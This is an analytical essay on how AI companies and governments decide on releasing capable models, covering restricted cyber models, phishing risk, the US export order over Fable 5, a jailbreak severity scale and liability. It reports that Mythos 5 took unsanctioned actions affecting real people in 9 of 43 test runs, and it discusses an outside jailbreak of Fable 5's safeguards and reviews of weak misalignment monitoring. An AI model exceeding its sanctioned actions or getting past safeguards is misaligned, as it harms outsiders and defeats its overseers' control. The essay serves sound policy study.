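Vetted defenders got Gemini 4 Argon without its usual guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, but on 1 October there was no date for general release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both outside testing and the company's own assessment. As with the other four releases, Google's public reasons were about hacking.

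### The ordinary route for phishing

Companies normally make models that are good at phishing available to the public. They set rules against fraud, give the models some training to refuse, and monitor for misuse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran the automated campaign in the volunteer study, were both publicly available. Opus 4.8 is far more capable than either, and Anthropic considers it safe enough to take over requests blocked on Fable 5.

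Suppose a new OpenAI model got 30% of a company's staff to click on its emails, up from 15% for the previous model, but was no better at hacking. The automated tests before release cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so the doubling might not appear in the Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group would find that the model had crossed no threshold. The chief executive would approve the release, and OpenAI's investigators might first notice the change when fraud increased.

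Anthropic's procedure could miss the same change, because its specialists look for catastrophic risks. The company restricted Mythos Preview even though no policy required it to, and it could do the same over phishing. But it acted on Mythos Preview because its tests had found a striking jump in hacking ability, and without a comparable test of deception it would have no such result to act on.

Withholding a model solely because of its phishing ability would achieve little while attackers can use open-weight models instead. But measuring that ability and showing the result to the people who decide on release would burden a company much less than a delay would.

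### What the companies weighed

The main argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders a head start. Suppose a model can find 10,000 serious flaws and its partners fix 500 a week. They could fix 4,500 in the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Attackers who then got the same ability could still use the other 5,500. Splitting the model prolonged the head start, since Fable 5's users did not get the ability. With phishing, defenders have no comparable list of flaws to fix.

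Restriction also hurts defenders who are left out. Judging by the Firefox test, Mythos 5 is about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to produce a working exploit, so a legitimate tester outside Glasswing has a much weaker tool than a partner. Large firms are more likely to be partners, although small ones may need the help more. OpenAI's criteria-based programme partly addresses this, and Anthropic planned a more systematic way for security organisations to apply for Mythos 5.

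The companies do not list revenue among their reasons, but it must affect their decisions. While Mythos Preview was restricted, Anthropic could sell it only to a few partners. With Fable 5, it could sell nearly all of the new model's abilities to everyone, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and it expected very high demand. Commercial pressure therefore favours blocking a few dangerous functions over withholding a whole model. That approach can also be good for the public if the blocks work.

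There is outside evidence that the danger was real, although a sceptic might suspect that announcing a model as too dangerous to sell is a form of advertising. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could each take over a simulated company network from start to finish, with Mythos 5 succeeding in six of ten attempts. The network was small and undefended, so the result applies best to poorly protected organisations that an attacker has already entered. The simulation started after that entry, so it did not test common ways of getting in, such as phishing.

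### When a rival goes first

A company that restricts its model also has to consider what its competitors will do. Axios reported OpenAI's plans for a limited cyber release two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders keep their head start if a rival also restricts its release, because attackers still lack access, but they would lose it if the rival released a model without safeguards, however careful the first company had been.

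Anthropic changed its safety policy in February partly for this reason. Earlier versions had promised stricter safeguards as models grew more dangerous, in the hope that other companies and governments would follow. Some did, but Anthropic gave three reasons why the promises no longer worked:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for action by the whole industry.
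- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the more ambitious plans are nonbinding public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. The company also dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded its ability to control the model. According to Axios, Anthropic warns in the new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

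The obvious criticism is that a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching that point. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, and that admitting the problem was more honest. That is a good answer to a charge of concealment, but withdrawing the promise still leaves the public with less protection.

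OpenAI's experience in August suggests that companies can manage brief pauses. It stopped part of its training for two weeks, despite what it called "great cost and delays", and still released Astra within a month of the first warning. Anthropic's argument is stronger when applied to a pause of a year or more, when competitors could overtake a company and leave it with less influence over how the industry behaves.

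Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

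Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at a given kind of attack, and that a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. If OpenAI only had to stay ahead of the rival, it could drop to 61%. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes weaker once the rival's model is available, because attackers can use that model instead and each relaxation by OpenAI seems to add little risk. The requirement to tell the public may be the stronger check, because it lets outsiders challenge the company's reasoning.

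In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI based its case on the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on this clause. The clause also covers only the dangers that the framework tracks, which do not include phishing by a model without High or Critical hacking ability. The framework would therefore let OpenAI relax its safeguards against fraudulent emails to match a competitor without meeting the clause's conditions or announcing the change.

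## What governments can require or forbid

Companies usually decide who can use their models, but in June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic. Three days after the company released Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The dispute was about software flaws, not phishing, but it tested how far a government's existing powers extend. Most other rules on releasing models are more limited.

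### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to selected partners, on Tuesday 9 June. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Tech Brew's *Why the US gov forced Anthropic's top models offline* reports that on Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

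At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company says it had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its older models available.

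On 26 June, the Commerce Department relaxed the order to let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after reviewing what Lutnick called the "diversion risks now presented", Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported.

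### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might try to copy the model by distillation.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. David Sacks, formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks denied any link to an earlier quarrel over military use of Anthropic's models, which had led the government to put the company on a national security blacklist. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export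 controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...".

A source at Anthropic gave a different account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said that Amodei spoke to officials after they had told the company the controls were coming, and that his team explained why they thought the finding was minor. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not consider the finding serious, but not on whether the company had a real chance to avoid the order.

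Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to the law firm Steptoe.

There is a reasonable case for acting on a small finding. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. A minor bypass three days after launch could have been the first of several, and testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had already got the model to complete some steps of an attack. But Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled and could have withdrawn it at any time, so waiting a few days for better evidence was less risky than with open weights.

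### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are correct, the bypass gave attackers no new capability.

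The company had an obvious interest in this result, but others agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line". She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, by Reuters' count, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* gives its main arguments. The signatories wrote that other models could reproduce Amazon's results, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that defenders needed the best tools to fix old code before attackers exploited it. Not all of them favoured regulating AI, but if the government was going to restrict models, they wanted it to rely on scientific evaluation, make its rules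 democratically, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than public safety requires.

The signatories' claim that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws is hard to reconcile with their claim that losing the models put defenders in danger. Defenders lost little if other models were about as good, and if Anthropic's were much better, as its Firefox test suggests, the government had more reason to worry about who could use them. The signatories' narrower point, that Amazon's technique did not unlock whatever made the model exceptional, is stronger.

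The remedy, a new classifier, supports that point. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce Amazon's results. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user gets much the same answer. The classifier also mistakenly flagged more legitimate requests from programmers.

The government has not published evidence to answer the critics. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. An undisclosed finding could reconcile the two accounts, but on the public evidence,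 the response was out of proportion to the jailbreak.

### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis of the order was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department relied partly on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

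Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rule fits a hosted model badly, because a deemed export requires a company to release the technology itself, and people who use Fable 5 receive answers without seeing the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

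According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that users can copy a model by distillation, so access amounts to release. The essay's counterargument is that a skilled person can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export.

The analogy is good but not decisive, because distillation is easier to do on an industrial scale, as the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba suggest. That scale would justify limiting heavy use by suspicious accounts, but not cutting off every foreigner. The order's scope is also hard to defend because Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, then applied the restriction to foreign nationals everywhere.

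No court had ruled on these questions when Commerce withdrew the controls. Anthropic objected but complied, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the withdrawal.

The same rules exempt software that its developer has widely disseminated. Published model weights seem to fit this exemption better than a hosted service does. If they do, the power is weakest over the publication of weights, which is the only form of release that nobody can reverse.

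Members of both parties questioned the order. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, says the order appears to be a significant new use of export powers. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said this kind of letter did not require such a review. The European Commission called the episode a reason to strengthen Europe's "technological sovereignty".

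Commerce could try the same approach with a model notable only for spearphishing. State intelligence services do use models for phishing, as the Russian campaign against Ukrainian and other European organisations showed, so officials could again cite the risk of foreign espionage. But under an order based on nationality, a company that checked its users' identities could comply and still serve American fraudsters. The earlier order stopped everyone from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality.

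### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates jailbreaks on four axes. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets much further than with existing tools, especially if the help speeds up experts |
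| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one (CJS-1). Reviewers can raise the level if the formula's result seems too low, but they cannot lower it.

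A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would also score zero or close to it. This means Anthropic drafted a scale that supports its own side of a recent dispute, although comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge it. Amazon also worked on the scale, which gives some protection against bias. A common scale still would not settle who does the scoring when a company and a government disagree, and no level on it requires either to act.

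The scale would be of little use for assessing most phishing. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud with no technical element, so a jailbreak that produced only fraudulent messages would fall outside the scale. Even if the scale covered fraud, such a jailbreak would score low for capability gain, because open-weight models already write persuasive emails. The top score for capability gain also goes to help that accelerates experts, while a model that writes phishing emails probably helps novices most.

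### Which instruments can stop a release

Six other instruments in the United States, Britain and the European Union relate to the release of new models. Most either require companies to disclose information or invite them to cooperate.

| Instrument | Can it stop a release? | Effect on a model notable only for spearphishing |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes in practice, on a disputed legal basis | Possible if officials fear foreign espionage |
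| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Early government access, if the model counts as having advanced cyber capabilities |
| Testing by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | No | A warning, if the testers measure deception |
| White House Accord | No | Audits of whatever controls the company has |
| California's SB 53 | No | Disclosure, with little specific to fraud |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much the same, from 2027 |
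| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably the best fit, if the fraud is on a large scale |

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) a week before the release of Fable 5. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The final text rules out using the part of the order that sets up this framework to create a mandatory licence for new models.

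The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The agency could count deceiving employees among these capabilities, since phishing is a common way into a network, but outsiders cannot know whether it does. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, asked the president to publish the framework and develop it openly.

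"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. Kessler told Congress that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore the order's procedure, and that companies now know this. A company deciding whether to cooperate has to take that seriously, even if it thinks it would win in court.

### Government testing and the White House Accord

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release by agreement with the developers, and neither can block a release. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that many developers already share information with CAISI and other parts of the government through voluntary channels. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he asked policymakers to strengthen those channels instead of building new ones. The Forum's members would have to comply with any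 new system.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. These commitments are useful, but Anthropic can withdraw them.

Such testing could still influence the release of a model that was good at phishing, but only if someone tests for that ability. If CAISI found that a model doubled the rate at which employees fell for fraudulent emails, the developer would find it hard to ignore the result. A favorable result, however, gives a company little security. If Reuters' source is right, Anthropic had the government's approval for Fable 5 and lost the model three days later.

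On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears in later reports under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
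- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

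The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks that companies should monitor, but it does not name fraud. An auditor checks whether a company's controls work, so if a company has no control for phishing, the auditor may have nothing to check. The accord would help more if the minimum standards due in January included a way to measure deception.

### State and European law

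California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that develop the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The law does not give the state power to approve or block a release.

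SB 53 comes closer to covering fraud than most companies' thresholds do. One of its catastrophic scenarios is a model committing theft, expressly including theft by false pretences, without meaningful human oversight. A model that ran a scam by itself could meet that description. But a single incident must also cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, which excludes almost any realistic series of small frauds. If a gang closely directed the model, the theft might not qualify even if losses exceeded $1 billion.

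The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. From January 2027, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The department also supervises banks and insurers, which see fraud losses directly, but the law does not make fraud a separate ground for action.

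The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that gives a regulator express power over whether a general-purpose model stays on the market. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

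The Act's definition of systemic risk requires effects on a large scale but not a single incident. Thousands of small frauds could in principle count together. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, makes this reading more plausible. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess, and two of them are relevant:

- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those that become possible because a model makes attacking much easier for beginners.
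- Harmful manipulation covers models that distort people's behaviour by deceiving large populations or important decision-makers, including through personalised targeting.

A model that wrote individually tailored lies to a million people would fit the second description well, but the Code seems aimed mostly at threats to democracy and fundamental rights, and OpenAI's 2026 framework, which uses nearly the same wording, gives political examples. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission would have to adopt the broader reading and show that the model added a significant risk, which would be difficult while small open-weight models can write effective phishing emails.

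### Laws against the fraudster

Fraud is illegal whatever tool the criminal uses. In the United States, anyone who uses electronic messages in a scheme to defraud commits wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 covers any dishonest false statement made for gain, with a maximum sentence of 10 years. The Act also makes it an offence to supply a program knowing that it is designed for fraud. This offence would cover someone who sold a model built for phishing, but not the developer of a general model that criminals misuse.

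Trump's June order tells the Attorney General to give priority to cases, including those under the wire fraud statute, in which people use AI to break into or damage a computer, or to further another crime during a break-in. A criminal who uses a model to persuade a clerk to pay a false invoice, without breaking into any computer, commits wire fraud but seems to fall outside the priority. Many business email compromise schemes work this way.

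Punishment deters only as far as criminals expect to face it. If π is the chance that one attempted fraud leads to a conviction, and F is what a conviction costs the fraudster, the smallest gain worth pursuing becomes

v* = (c + πF) / p

In the earlier example, an automated attack cost five cents and succeeded 1% of the time, so any target worth more than $5 was profitable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one attempt in ten million leads to a conviction, and that the fraudster would pay $1 million to avoid it. The expected punishment is then ten cents per attempt, which raises the minimum profitable target to $15. Doubling the penalty raises it to $25. Small changes in expected punishment matter more when an attack costs so little. But if a gang's home country will not prosecute or extradite its members, the probability of conviction, π, is close to zero and a longer sentence has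 almost no effect.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. The bill would increase the maximum punishments for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI, but it would not limit the release of models.

In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a rule that would have made it illegal for a business to provide goods or services that it knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for unlawful impersonation. The commission gave AI services that generate text, images or video as an example. Such a rule suits phishing better than a test before release, because it depends on what a company can learn about a customer's purpose. The words "reason to know" matter because, if only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by monitoring its accounts less. But the rule would not help much against open-weight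 models.

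## Who ought to decide

No American statute requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a requirement in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's biggest firms were shaping the rules to suit themselves. They disagree about several kinds of authority, which don't all have to belong to the same body.

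### Four questions

Releasing an AI model raises questions about who sets the limit on acceptable risk, who tests the model against that limit, who decides whether to restrict it, and who compensates people harmed by its use. Drink-driving law divides similar responsibilities among several parties. A legislature sets the alcohol limit, the police measure the driver's breath, a court decides whether to take away the licence, and the driver or an insurer compensates anyone the driver injures.

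| Question | Who answers it now for a large American model | Who else could |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The company, in its own framework | A legislature or an agency |
| Who measures the model? | The company, with some outsiders it invites | Government testers or licensed auditors |
| Who decides on release? | The company's leaders | An agency that can block a release |
| Who answers for the harm? | The criminal, if caught; often the victim or a bank | The developer, through the courts |

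A company that holds the first three powers has a conflict of interest. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old safety policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive, largely because it requires less. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". They also confirm that the February rewrite removed the references to cyber operations without explanation. A legislature would find it hard to drop a threshold so quietly.

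It also matters who applies a risk threshold, as well as who writes it, because honest people can read the same evidence differently. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR examines Anthropic's account of the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

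### Amodei's plan and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the proposed law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Together, these would take most of the authority away from the companies.

Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions to prevent arbitrary and secret ones (Stanton, 2026: *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic has good reason to ask for this because it lost Fable 5 to a private letter in June. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says a qualified agency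 would run the capability thresholds and describes the result as close to a licence to train. In their own essay, published the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

Sacks objects mainly to the cost. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him describing the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and saying they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion, but 40% from one earning $50 million. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, the cut-off in California's law, would limit the cost to at most 4% of revenue for those still covered.

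That exemption would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would also cover some developers of small downloadable models. VandeHei and Allen note that these models have long worried safety advocates. The gap may be tolerable in a rule about novel exploits, if only a few rich companies can build models that write them. It would be much more serious for phishing, because small open-weight models already write effective personalised emails.

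Some people who want regulation also suspect regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects President Trump's view that no rules are needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This concern has some basis. A leaked Anthropic draft bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

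The new proposal would bind Anthropic too, but that doesn't disprove the charge of regulatory capture, since a company may gain from a burden that hurts its rivals more. A better safeguard would be to have people with no stake in the leading companies write the thresholds and exemptions.

Any of this will be hard to enact. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Trump could veto a bill. States may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

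### Companies

The case for letting companies decide on release is that they know their models best and can act within hours. Sacks takes this view in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Companies sometimes hold back without being ordered to. For example, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its own security and the model's alignment.

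The main objection to letting companies decide is that a company keeps the revenue from a release while strangers bear most of the losses. If a fraudster pays $200 for access and steals $50,000 with the model's help, the company is $200 better off unless the fraud damages its reputation or leads to a lawsuit. Competition adds to the pressure to release. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

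### Governments

A government can bind every company, and voters can remove it. It also has more evidence than any developer, because it can combine police complaints, bank reports and court records about fraud committed with many different models, while a company sees only the misuse on its own service. A government is therefore the natural body to decide how much fraud is acceptable.

The Fable 5 order shows the danger of letting a government decide on releases without a proper procedure. Officials acted on unpublished evidence after a warning from a competitor's chief executive. Even if nobody meant to favour a firm, outsiders can't verify that when the process is secret.

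Governments can also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to greet another tree. A law that set a deadline for each decision could reduce both problems, though legislators would still have to pass and update it.

Testing also requires expertise, and even skilled testers can cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. A government that tested phishing on the public would also need strict rules, because the test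 itself deceives people.

### Independent evaluators

An outside evaluator doesn't profit from a release, but it can examine only what the company lets it see. METR worked with Anthropic on several assessments in autumn 2026, under different terms. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the danger that models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November.

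| Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | Mostly information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores; some tests of its own over ten business days | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive unpublished data | Could redact it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

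In October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. That reasoning weakens as models improve. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

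Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could not have learned this without the review. An outside reviewer can therefore check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the published version gives too favourable a picture. But the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's own document and ran no tests, so they were unlikely to discover problems that the company had missed or omitted. If such a document omitted phishing, a reviewer could point out the gap but could not estimate how well the model deceives people.

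Anthropic has since widened METR's access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The November assessment shows that Anthropic can still redact evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's summary. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

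Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

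Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, who have legal powers that METR lacks. Legislation could give evaluators a right of access and protect their reports from company edits, but it would not by itself supply enough qualified people or weaken their social ties. Working with several companies at once may help a little. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so no single company controlled all its access.

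### Courts

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of a system of approvals. One advantage is that no official has to predict which models will be dangerous. Another is that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for risks that regulators haven't thought of.

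For each dollar of harm, the developer can expect to pay about

λ = t × w × s

where t is the chance that victims can trace the harm to the model, w is their chance of then winning in court, and s is the developer's share of the blame. These figures are invented:

| | t | w | s | Developer pays per $1 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small frauds | 1% | 20% | 10% | $200,000 |
| One large attack using a novel exploit | 80% | 40% | 25% | $80 million |

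Holding developers liable would do little to prevent fraud, because victims rarely know which model wrote the message, and recovering a tenth of a $10,000 loss would not cover a lawyer's fees. Group claims would help only if someone could trace the messages to a model. Liability gives developers a much stronger incentive to prevent a large attack, but courts act only after the damage is done, and a small developer may go bankrupt before it pays.

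Europe's stricter product-liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, may not help fraud victims much. They let people claim without proving that the producer was at fault, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss.

Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. He writes that complying with AI law should not protect a company from being sued, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The threat of lawsuits would keep some pressure on companies to deal with risks that the regulator's tests miss.

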